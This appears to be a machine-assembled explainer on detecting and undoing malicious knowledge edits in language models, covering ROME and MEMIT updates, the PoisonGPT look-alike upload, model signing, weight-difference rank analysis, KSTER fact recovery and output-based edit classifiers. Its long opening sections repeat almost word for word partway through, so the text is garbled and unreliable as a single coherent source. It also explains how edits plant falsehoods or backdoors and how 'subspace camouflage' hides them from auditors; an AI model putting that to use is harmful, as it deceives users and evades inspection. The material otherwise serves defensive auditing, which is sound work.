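# Detecting and reversing malicious knowledge edits in language models

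## What a malicious edit changes, and how to check a model against its original

A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes a language model give a new answer to a question about one fact while leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers developed the technique to update facts that a model learned from its training text and that have since gone out of date, because retraining a large model to correct one fact costs far more than the correction is worth. An edit needs as little as one example and a few seconds or minutes of computing, whether it corrects a fact or makes the model repeat a falsehood.

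Researchers represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the original object with an edited object. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Olaf Scholz" before the edit and "Friedrich Merz" after it. An attacker uses the same procedure to insert a false object.

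Attackers and maintainers want the same things from an edit. The model should give the new answer, keep giving it when the question is reworded, and answer unrelated questions as before. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the misuse of editing, cites success rates for the editing method ROME on the small model GPT2-XL of 99.8% on the edited question and 88.1% on rewordings. It also lists abuses that other researchers have demonstrated: planting medical misinformation, raising a model's bias across many topics by inserting one biased sentence, weakening safety training, and installing backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger in the input activates.

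Editing methods differ in where they put the new fact. Locate-and-edit methods change particular weight matrices in the model's middle layers. ROME does this for one fact in one matrix, MEMIT spreads a batch of facts over several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a projection step that limits interference with other knowledge. Meta-learning methods such as MEND and MALMEN train a second network to predict the weight change. Once that network is trained, MEND can put ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170. Memory-based methods keep the original weights and attach a store of new facts. *MEMOIR* (2025), a paper on a later editing method, describes two of them. GRACE looks edits up in a codebook, and WISE routes each prompt to either the original memory or an edited side memory. In-context editing adds text to the prompt and leaves the weights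 unchanged.

ROME's change is worth writing out, because its shape is what gives it away. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, and a matrix W in that block turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, Wk. At the last token of the subject's name, k depends mostly on who or what the subject is. ROME first finds an output t that leads the model to produce the edited object. It then changes W so that this one key yields t:

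W' = W + u·vᵀ, where u = t − Wk and v = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The product u·vᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the vector v. Since vᵀk equals 1, the new matrix gives W'k = Wk + u = t, as intended. For any other key k₂, the output shifts by u multiplied by vᵀk₂. The matrix C, which summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, usually a sample of Wikipedia, is used to keep vᵀk₂ small for those keys.

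### Who could tamper, and what an inspector has to work with

The most obvious suspect is someone who downloads an open model from a hub such as Hugging Face, alters it and uploads the result under a new name. In one scenario from the *Position* paper, someone publishes a model fine-tuned to summarize news. It does summarize news better, but it also contains a few political edits. Nobody on the platform checks that the published weights came solely from the training described on the model's page. An employee with access to the weights could do the same inside a company. A service that passes users' prompts to a remote model can slip an in-context edit into each prompt without access to the weights.

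In 2023 the French company Mithril Security publicly demonstrated that an edited model could be re-uploaded under a name resembling the original developer's. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how they edited the open model GPT-J-6B to answer one specific question falsely, left its performance elsewhere intact, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Asked who first landed on the moon, the model answered Yuri Gagarin, but standard benchmarks did not expose the edit. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the account was called "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the laboratory that made the original. The page carried a notice that it was a research project. Huynh told the reporter that the upload had little impact because it was a weak base model with one wrong fact, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how many people would have used such a model.

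An inspector's options for dealing with a maliciously edited model depend on what they have and what they know. They may have the original weights to compare against, only the altered weights, or only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Or they may suspect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The work is by far the easiest when they have a trusted original.

### File hashes and signatures

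A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, called a digest, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. Changing even one weight in a model file changes its digest. Comparing the digests of PoisonGPT and EleutherAI's original file would have shown that the files differed, regardless of PoisonGPT's benchmark scores.

The difficulty is getting the right digest. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum shows only that a file matches an expected digest, so a checksum that comes with a malicious file is no evidence that the file is benign. This limits the checks that hubs offer. The command `hf cache verify`, documented in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, compares local files with the checksums on the hub. It catches a corrupted download or a file changed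 on the user's disk. But a user who had downloaded PoisonGPT from the look-alike account would have seen every checksum match.

Signatures tie the digest to an identity. The common format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It then writes each file's path and digest into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. To verify the model, the user's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the public key.

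A publisher can sign a model with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key, or can use "keyless" signing through a service called Sigstore (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). For keyless signing, the publisher logs in with an ordinary online identity, Sigstore issues a certificate that expires soon afterwards, and a public log records the event. According to Sigstore, the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

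In the verification command on IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models, the user must specify the expected signer (an IBM address) and the IBM login server that authenticates it. Specifying the signer is essential because a valid signature from another address doesn't show that the files came from IBM. A successful check shows that the files are byte for byte the ones this identity signed, but not whether the signer edited the model beforehand.

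Some companies have begun signing models, but adoption is patchy. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates the signing of all NVIDIA-published models in the company's catalog to March 2025. Google's hub Kaggle built a prototype that signs each model during upload, under the uploader's account identity, and displays the result, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said that by July 2026 version 1.1 was out and 1.2 was close. He described frameworks such as PyTorch refusing to load a model with a bad signature as still in the future. IBM labels its own signing feature experimental.

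Kaggle's arrangement deals with impersonation, since a model from "EleuterAI" would carry that account's identity and not EleutherAI's. But it doesn't stop attackers from signing their own malicious models. PoisonGPT would have received a valid signature on upload, and a user who missed the dropped "h" would have seen a reassuring badge.

The other limit is that a hash shows only whether files are identical, and honest copies of a model usually fail that test. Quantizing a model (storing its weights in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine), converting it to another format, and fine-tuning it all change the files. Many of the copies in circulation have been changed in one of these ways, so a mismatch with the developer's digest is weak evidence of tampering. The OMS group plans to address this with a signed statement that model B is a quantization of model A. The present format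 holds one such statement per file, so Maruseac expects that a long chain of conversions would produce tens of signature files. Version 2 is supposed to combine them. The statement would still be only as trustworthy as its signer, but an inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them directly.

### Subtracting the weights

Maruseac argues for signing models on the grounds that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. This is too pessimistic when the original model's weights are available to subtract, though it is fair for a model examined by eye on its own.

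The inspector loads both models, matches their matrices by name and subtracts each original matrix from its counterpart. If someone only converted the file format at the same numerical precision, every difference is zero, and the conversion explains the mismatched hash. Otherwise, the first clue is which matrices changed. A ROME edit changes one matrix, MEMIT changes a handful in the middle layers, and full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them.

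The rank of the difference between a model and its original is a much better sign of editing than the number of changed entries. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix that ROME edits measures 4,096 by 14,336, so it has 58,720,256 entries. A rank-one update generally changes almost all of them, even if it inserts only one false fact about the moon landing. Yet the vectors u and v determine the whole update, and together they contain only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers, about one for every 3,200 entries. We would not expect ordinary training to make such a simple change to a single matrix and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

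To measure the rank, the inspector computes the singular value decomposition of the difference, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from largest to smallest. In exact arithmetic, a ROME edit would give only one nonzero piece. But editing code rounds the updated weights to the precision of the file, so the realized change differs from the intended one, a point Tanveer makes about weight modifications in general. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 to such a weight disappears, and a larger one is rounded to the nearest available value. The rounding errors follow no pattern and have full rank. In practice, the inspector therefore sees one large singular value above a floor of small ones, and the number to report is how many are clearly above this floor, since a routine that counts every nonzero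 singular value would return something close to 4,096.

If the suspect model is quantized, the inspector should quantize the trusted original with the same tool and settings before subtracting it from the suspect. Otherwise, the difference consists largely of quantization error. If the settings are unknown, a small edit may not be visible.

Repair is easy by comparison. Copying the original matrix back removes the edit exactly, whichever method made it and even if the inspector never learns what the edit changed. Methods that work without the original can only approximate this. In most cases it makes sense to delete the suspect model and use the original.

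### Recovering the edited facts from the difference

It is still worth studying the difference before deleting it, because people may have relied on the model for months and will want to know which answers were false.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of what was edited can be recovered from the update matrix. The paper presents its method, KSTER, as an attack. If a company edits a model to erase private data, anyone with the versions from before and after the edit could work out what the company erased. An auditor can run the same calculation, as the paper suggests.

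The first step is to estimate the number of edits from the rank of the update. When a batch editor such as MEMIT inserts N facts, the update to a layer generally has rank N, so the number of large singular values equals the number of edits. This works only up to the matrix's maximum rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows cannot have a rank above 4,096, so a batch of 10,000 edits would only show up as full rank. The next step is to find the subjects. In ROME's formula, the vector v is the subject's key multiplied by C⁻¹ and rescaled, so multiplying the update by C recovers the key up to a scale factor. For MEMIT, the same multiplication recovers the space spanned by all N keys. The inspector then takes a list of candidate subjects, puts each into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of {} is", computes its key in the unedited model, and measures how much of that key lies inside the recovered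 space. The N best-fitting candidates are the predicted subjects. A generic sentence is enough because the key barely changes with the wording around the name.

To find the relation, KSTER tries many prompt templates with each subject and compares the two models' uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy. Editing makes a model extremely confident on the edited prompt, so the right template tends to be the one with the largest drop in entropy from the original model to the altered one, relative to the entropy that remains. Given the subject in that template, the original model outputs the original object and the altered model outputs the edited one.

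Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with facts from two standard collections, CounterFact (sentences to complete) and zsRE (questions). The table gives the range across models for MEMIT in batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits. The last row covers only batches of 100.

| What KSTER recovers | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subjects | 93–100% | 98–99% |
| Exact prompt, first guess | 35–57% | 4–40% |
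| Exact prompt, among 20 guesses | 94–99% | 55–90% |
| Original object, among 20 guesses | 74–81% | 42–65% |

Subject recovery was about as good for AlphaEdit. It was perfect for ROME, though on only five single-edit runs per model and collection. Comparing outputs alone did much worse on large batches. On Llama 3 with 100 edits, picking the subjects whose next-word predictions had shifted most found 43% to 69% of the edited subjects.

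These figures generously assume that the inspector has both sets of weights, knows the attacker's editing algorithm and settings, has an estimate of C, and holds lists that contain the true subjects and prompts. Some of these assumptions matter less than one would expect. For MEMIT, 100 text samples gave as good an estimate of C as the default 100,000, and enlarging the subject list from 2,000 names to 10 million reduced recall by at most 3%. But the calculation cannot identify a subject that is missing from the list, which handicaps an auditor who has no idea what the edit was about.

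Prompt recovery also fails in recognizable ways. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the true template, about where the group was created, ranked 17th, behind templates about headquarters and other locations. The edit had apparently generalized to any prompt about a place. In other cases the edit worked poorly, uncertainty rose instead of falling, and the true template ranked between 700th and 1,000th out of 1,000.

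An attacker who knows the method can interfere with it. Sun and colleagues propose "subspace camouflage" as a privacy defense, in which the editor mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update without changing its effect on the real subjects. With 100 MEMIT edits, this moved the average rank of the true subjects among 2,000 candidates from 51, which is near-perfect recovery, to 394, and the edits worked as well as before. Stronger camouflage began to damage the edits. The camouflaged update still has low rank and changes the same matrices, so it hides which facts changed but not that the model was edited. Restoring the original weights still removes the edits completely.

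### When the edit sits inside an honest fine-tune

Sun and colleagues compare a model immediately before and after editing. In the news-summary scenario, the re-uploaded model has also been fine-tuned, so it differs from the original by F + u·vᵀ, where F is the change from fine-tuning and u·vᵀ is the malicious edit. F is nonzero in many matrices and usually has high rank. But F has low rank if the fine-tuning used LoRA, a popular method that saves compute by training small low-rank additions to the weights. A low-rank change is then no longer suspicious.

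*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, points out that a model's movement away from its base does not by itself prove tampering. It therefore compares the suspect model with an honest fine-tune made by the same recipe, to see whether the suspect moved further from the base. The poisoned models had moved further at both model sizes tested. This audit requires knowing the recipe, which an attacker can misreport. The poisoned models were also trained on data that was half malicious. Editing one fact changes a model far less, so I would not expect a measure of overall drift to catch such an edit reliably.

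## What a malicious edit changes, and how to check a model against its original

A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes a language model give a new answer to a question about one fact while leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers developed the technique because some of the facts a model learns from its training text go out of date, and retraining a large model to correct one of them costs far more than the correction is worth. An edit needs as little as one example and a few seconds or minutes of computing, whether the editor wants to correct a fact or make the model repeat a falsehood.

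Researchers represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the original object with an edited object. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz before the edit and Friedrich Merz after it. An attacker uses the same procedure to insert a false object.

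Attackers and maintainers want the same things from an edit. The model should give the new answer, keep giving it when the question is reworded, and leave its answers to unrelated questions unchanged. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the misuse of editing, cites success rates of 99.8% on the edited question and 88.1% on rewordings for the editing method ROME on the small model GPT2-XL. It also lists abuses that other researchers have demonstrated: planting medical misinformation, raising a model's bias across many topics by inserting one biased sentence, weakening safety training, and installing backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger in the input switches on.

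Editing methods differ in where they put the new fact. Locate-and-edit methods compute a change to particular weight matrices in the model's middle layers. ROME does this for one fact in one matrix, MEMIT spreads a batch of facts over several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a projection step that limits interference with other knowledge. Meta-learning methods such as MEND and MALMEN train a second network to predict the weight change. Once that network is trained, MEND can put ten facts into a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in under 7 seconds, compared with almost 170 seconds for MEMIT. Memory-based methods keep the original weights and attach a store of new facts. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes two of them, GRACE and WISE. GRACE looks edits up in a codebook, and WISE routes each prompt to either the original memory or an edited side memory. An in-context edit adds text to the prompt and changes no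 weights.

ROME's change is worth writing out, because its shape is what gives it away. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, and a matrix W in that block turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, Wk. At the last token of the subject's name, k depends mostly on who or what the subject is. ROME first finds an output t that leads the model to produce the edited object. It then changes W so that this one key yields t:

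W' = W + u·vᵀ, where u = t − Wk and v = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, usually a sample of Wikipedia. Since vᵀk = 1, the new matrix gives W'k = Wk + u = t, as intended. For any other key k₂, the output shifts by u multiplied by vᵀk₂, and C is used to keep that number small for the keys of ordinary text. The matrix u·vᵀ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of v.

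### Who could tamper, and what an inspector has to work with

The most obvious suspect is someone who re-uploads an altered model. Model hubs such as Hugging Face let people download an open model, change it and share the result under a new name. Youssef and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone publishes a model fine-tuned to summarize news. The model does summarize news better, but it also contains a few political edits. They note that the hubs have no procedure for checking that published weights came solely from the training described on the model's page. An employee with access to the weights could make similar edits inside a company. A service that passes users' prompts to a remote model could add an in-context edit to each prompt without access to the weights.

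In 2023 the company Mithril Security publicly demonstrated that an attacker could edit an open model and re-upload it. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J-6B to spread misinformation on one specific task while leaving its other performance intact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not expose the edit. When asked who first landed on the moon, the model answered Yuri Gagarin. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the account was named "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the laboratory that made the original model. The page carried a notice that it was a research project. In the same report, Huynh described the impact as small because this was a weak base model with one wrong fact. The demonstration did not measure how many people would have been fooled.

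An inspector's options for dealing with a maliciously edited model depend on their access and knowledge. They may have the original weights to compare against, only the altered weights, or only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Or they may suspect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The task is by far the easiest when they have a trusted original.

### File hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, the digest, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. Changing even one weight changes the digest. Comparing PoisonGPT's digest with that of EleutherAI's original file would have shown that the files differed, however well PoisonGPT did on benchmarks.

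The difficulty is getting the right digest. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum shows that a file matches an expected digest, and that a digest supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the file is benign. The `hf cache verify` command, described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, compares local files with the checksums on the hub. It catches a corrupted download or a file that somebody changed on the user's own disk, but every checksum would match for a copy of PoisonGPT downloaded from the look-alike account.

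Signatures tie the digest to an identity. The format with the most industry backing is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It then writes each file's path and digest into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and the signature is stored in a separate file, so the model is unchanged. To verify the model, the user's program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the public key.

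The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or "keyless" signing through a service called Sigstore (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). In keyless signing, the publisher logs in with an ordinary online identity, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the event. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

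IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models gives a command in which the user names the expected signer (an IBM address) and the IBM login server that confirms that identity. Naming the signer matters as much as the cryptography, because a valid signature from another address can still be worthless. A successful check shows that the files are byte for byte the ones this identity signed, but not whether the signer edited the model beforehand.

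Some organizations now sign their models, but adoption is uneven. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype built by Google's hub Kaggle that signs each model during upload, under the uploader's account identity, and displays the result. By July 2026 version 1.1 was out and 1.2 was close, said Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, in the foundation's podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). Google (2025) had planned to build the checks into machine-learning frameworks too, but Maruseac said that PyTorch refusing to load a model with a bad signature was still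 in the future. IBM labels its own signing feature experimental.

Kaggle's signing arrangement deals with impersonation, since a model from "EleuterAI" would carry that account's identity and not EleutherAI's. It does not stop attackers from signing malicious models under their own accounts. PoisonGPT would have received a valid signature on upload, and a user who didn't notice the missing "h" would have seen a reassuring badge.

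The other limit is that a hash check shows only whether the files match, and many honest models fail it. Quantizing a model (storing its weights in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine), converting it to another format, and fine-tuning it all change the files, so a mismatch with the developer's digest is weak evidence of tampering. Maruseac told OpenSSF that the planned solution is a signed statement that model B is, for example, a quantization of model A. The present format holds one such statement per file, so a long chain of conversions could produce tens of signature files, and the group wants version 2 to combine them. The statement is still only as trustworthy as its signer, but an inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them directly.

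### Subtracting the weights

In the same OpenSSF interview, Maruseac argues for signing models by saying that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. This is fair when someone inspects the weights by eye without the original, but too pessimistic when the original's weights are available to subtract.

The inspector loads both models, matches their matrices by name and subtracts each original from its counterpart. If someone only converted the file format and kept the same numerical precision, every difference is zero and the conversion explains the mismatched hash. If some differences are nonzero, their location is the first clue to how the model was changed. A ROME edit changes one matrix, MEMIT changes a handful in the middle layers, and full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them.

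The rank of the difference between a matrix and its original is a much better sign of editing than the number of changed entries. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix that ROME edits measures 4,096 by 14,336, so it has 58,720,256 entries. A rank-one update generally changes almost all of them, even when it inserts just one false fact about the moon landing. But the vectors u and v, which together contain only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers, determine the whole update. Ordinary training does not normally make such a simple change to one matrix and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

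To measure the rank, the inspector computes the singular value decomposition of the difference, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from largest to smallest. In exact arithmetic, a ROME edit would give one piece and then zeros. But editing code rounds its result to the precision of the file, so the realized change differs from the intended one, as Tanveer notes of his own weight modifications. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring values around 0.02 lie about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 to such a weight disappears, and a larger one lands on the nearest available value. The leftover errors follow no simple pattern and typically have full rank. In practice, the inspector sees one large singular value and many small ones. The number to report is how many are clearly larger than the rest, because a software routine that counted every nonzero singular value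 could return anything up to 4,096.

If the suspect model is quantized, the inspector should quantize the trusted original with the same tool and settings before subtracting it. Otherwise, quantization error will appear throughout the difference. If the settings are unknown, a small edit may not be visible.

Repair is much easier. Copying the original matrix back removes the edit exactly, whichever method made it, even if the inspector never learns which fact it changed. Methods that work without the original can only approximate this. If the suspect model offers nothing that the original lacks, it makes sense to delete the suspect model.

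### Recovering the edited facts from the difference

Studying the difference first is still useful because people may have relied on the model for months and will want to know which answers were false.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that the update matrix reveals much of this. They designed their method, KSTER, as an attack. If a company edits a model to erase private data, anyone who has the model from before and after the edit could work out what the company erased. An auditor can run the same calculation, as the paper suggests.

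The inspector first counts the edits. When a batch editor such as MEMIT inserts N facts, the update to a layer generally has rank N, so the number of large singular values equals the number of edits. A matrix with 4,096 rows cannot have a rank above 4,096, however, so a batch of 10,000 edits could not be counted this way. The inspector then looks for the subjects. In ROME's formula, the vector v is the subject's key multiplied by C⁻¹ and rescaled, so multiplying the update by C recovers a multiple of the key. For MEMIT, the same multiplication gives the space that all N keys span. The inspector puts each subject from a list of candidates into a generic sentence such as "The mother tongue of {} is" and reads its key from the unedited model. A generic sentence suffices because the key barely changes with the wording around the name. The inspector then measures how much of each key lies inside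 the recovered space, and the N best-fitting candidates are the predicted subjects.

To find the relation, KSTER tries many prompt templates with each subject and compares the two models' uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy. Editing makes a model extremely confident on the edited prompt, so the right template tends to be the one with the largest drop in entropy from the original model to the altered one, relative to the altered model's remaining entropy. Once the subject and prompt are known, the inspector can run the prompt on the original model to get the original object and on the altered model to get the edited one.

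Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using facts from two standard collections, CounterFact (sentences to complete) and zsRE (questions). The table gives the range across models for MEMIT with batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits, except for the last row, which covers only batches of 100.

| What KSTER recovers | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subjects | 93–100% | 98–99% |
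| Exact prompt, first guess | 35–57% | 4–40% |
| Exact prompt, among 20 guesses | 94–99% | 55–90% |
| Original object, among 20 guesses | 74–81% | 42–65% |

Subject recovery was about as good for AlphaEdit. It was perfect for ROME, though on only five single-edit runs per model and collection. Comparing outputs alone did much worse on large batches. On Llama 3 with 100 edits, picking the subjects whose next-word predictions had shifted most found between 43% and 69% of the edited subjects.

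These figures assume a well-informed inspector, who has both sets of weights, knows which editing algorithm the attacker used and with what settings, has an estimate of C, and holds lists that contain the true subjects and prompts. For MEMIT, estimating C took only 100 text samples, against a default of 100,000, and enlarging the subject list from 2,000 names to 10 million reduced recall by at most 3%. But the calculation cannot identify a subject that is missing from the list, which is a real handicap for an auditor who has no idea what the edit was about.

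Prompt recovery also fails in recognizable ways. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the true template, about where the group was created, ranked 17th, behind templates about headquarters and other locations, apparently because the edit had spread to location prompts in general. In other cases, the edit worked poorly, uncertainty rose instead of falling, and the true template ranked between 700th and last out of 1,000.

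An attacker who knows the method can interfere with it by using "subspace camouflage", which Sun and colleagues propose as a privacy defense. The editor mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update without changing its effect on the real ones. With 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the average position of the true subjects among 2,000 candidates went from 51, which indicates near-perfect recovery, to 394, and the edits worked as well as before. Stronger camouflage began to damage the edits, and AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%. The camouflaged update still has low rank and sits in the same matrices, so it hides which facts changed but not that the model was edited. Restoring the original weights still undoes it completely.

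### When the edit sits inside an honest fine-tune

KSTER's tests compare a model immediately before and after editing, but the re-uploaded news summarizer has also been fine-tuned. Its weights therefore differ from the original's by F + u·vᵀ, where F is the change from fine-tuning and u·vᵀ is the malicious edit. Full fine-tuning makes F nonzero in nearly every matrix and usually of high rank. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, trains small low-rank additions to the weights. F then has low rank too, so low rank is no longer a sign of a malicious edit.

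Movement away from the base model does not by itself prove tampering, as *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, points out. *SilentCall* therefore compares the suspect model with an honest fine-tune made by the same recipe, to see whether the suspect moved further from the base model. At both model sizes, the poisoned version had. This audit requires knowing the recipe, which an attacker can misreport. Also, half the training data for the poisoned models was malicious. Editing a single fact changes a model far less, so a measure of overall drift could easily miss it.

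Looking at singular values matrix by matrix seems more promising. *Watch the Weights* (2025) decomposes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to find backdoors, and it detected all of them in five test models. Having the base seems to help, since decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone gave perfect detection on two of the five models but was no better than chance on one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a further step, translating the main directions of the difference into ranked lists of vocabulary words, so the inspector doesn't need a list of candidates.

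Those methods target backdoors, but a ROME edit may well stand out in the same way. Youssef and colleagues found that in GPT2-XL the edit is the largest rank-one component of the whole edited matrix, whereas fine-tuning usually changes weights by much less than their own size. An inspector would look for one matrix with an outlying singular value that its neighbors lack or, after a rank-16 LoRA, one with 17 large singular values where the others have 16. This is an inference from the structure of the update and isn't based on a measured detection rate. The edit also stands out less in models newer than GPT2-XL.

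An attacker who fine-tunes a model first and edits it last leaves the edit at full strength, but an edit partly wears off if an innocent third party later fine-tunes the tampered model. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later training less well than facts the model learned originally. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured the loss across 254 configurations. On zsRE, the success rate of edits fell by an average of 16% of its starting value in GPT-J and by about 40% in Llama 2 and GPT2-XL. In one of the largest drops, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 went from 93% to 50% after LoRA. Fine-tuning can therefore leave many of the falsehoods in place, and erasing an edit does not always restore the truth. After one edit moved a man's employer from Paris to Philadelphia,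 fine-tuning removed Philadelphia, but the model then answered London.

Someone who wants to keep the fine-tune and remove the edit therefore has to change the suspect matrix directly. Restoring the original matrix removes the edit, along with any changes fine-tuning made to that matrix. A less precise option is to train only the edited layers further. When Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the edits' success on CounterFact fell from 100% to 58%, compared with 91% after training all layers, but the model scored 65% on the new task instead of 81%.

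## Finding and undoing edits through the model's inputs and outputs

An inspector who cannot load a model's weights can still send the model questions and read its answers. Some companies that offer models over the internet also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Grok for the top eight and Claude for none.

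The obvious check is to compare the model's answers with an encyclopedia. This catches a planted falsehood if the inspector happens to ask about it, but unedited models also make mistakes, so the inspector can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether someone planted it. General benchmarks are of little use and failed to expose PoisonGPT. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) planted misinformation in Llama 3 8B with ROME, and the model's accuracy on a standard set of yes/no questions fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%.

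### Telling an edited answer from a learned one

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether a model's answer comes from an edit. To check a fact, an inspector writes a prompt containing its subject and relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The wording needn't match the attacker's. A real inspector wouldn't know the original editing prompts, so the experiments used only paraphrases of them.

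The inspector runs the prompt and, at its last token, records the final layer's hidden state (the numbers the model uses to represent that token) and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. Both go into AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds many simple decision trees in sequence, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their results. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

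The researchers made 1,000 edits for each combination of model, editing method and fact collection, and kept those that also worked on a paraphrase. The table gives the F1 scores on GPT-J, out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of edits the classifier catches).

| Editing method | zsRE, both features | CounterFact, both features | CounterFact, probabilities alone |
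|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 76.5 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

Half the facts in each test were edited, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7. By that standard, the results for MEND and MALMEN on CounterFact are poor. The classifier that scored 76.5 for MEND caught 96.1% of the edits, but its precision of 63.5% implies that it also flagged about 55% of the unedited facts.

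Reading hidden states requires running the model oneself, but a remote service may provide the probabilities. Ten probabilities worked almost as well as 1,000. The switch changed the F1 score by less than two points for every editing method on GPT-J, but lowered it by up to nine points on GPT2-XL.

Like KSTER, the classifier relies on the model's unusually high confidence in edited answers. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that GPT2-XL gave the original objects an average probability of 4.5% before editing. It gave the edited objects 87% after ROME and 61% after MEMIT. The contrast is weaker for the meta-learning methods, because MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts and MALMEN raises it only slightly for edited ones.

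The contrast was also much weaker in Llama 3.2, where the average probability rose from about 0.002% to 0.02% after ROME. Those values are surprisingly low for edits that worked, so they may partly reflect how the measurement split the objects into tokens. Still, a detector that relies on overconfidence could do worse on newer models, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* covers only GPT2-XL and GPT-J, released in 2019 and 2021.

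Some of the classifier's success probably came from recognizing the objects that the edits had inserted, not just from differences in confidence. In a harder test, each edited fact had an unedited counterpart with the same object. For example, the edited fact "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" was paired with "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". The F1 score for MEMIT on zsRE fell from 88.7 to 71.3.

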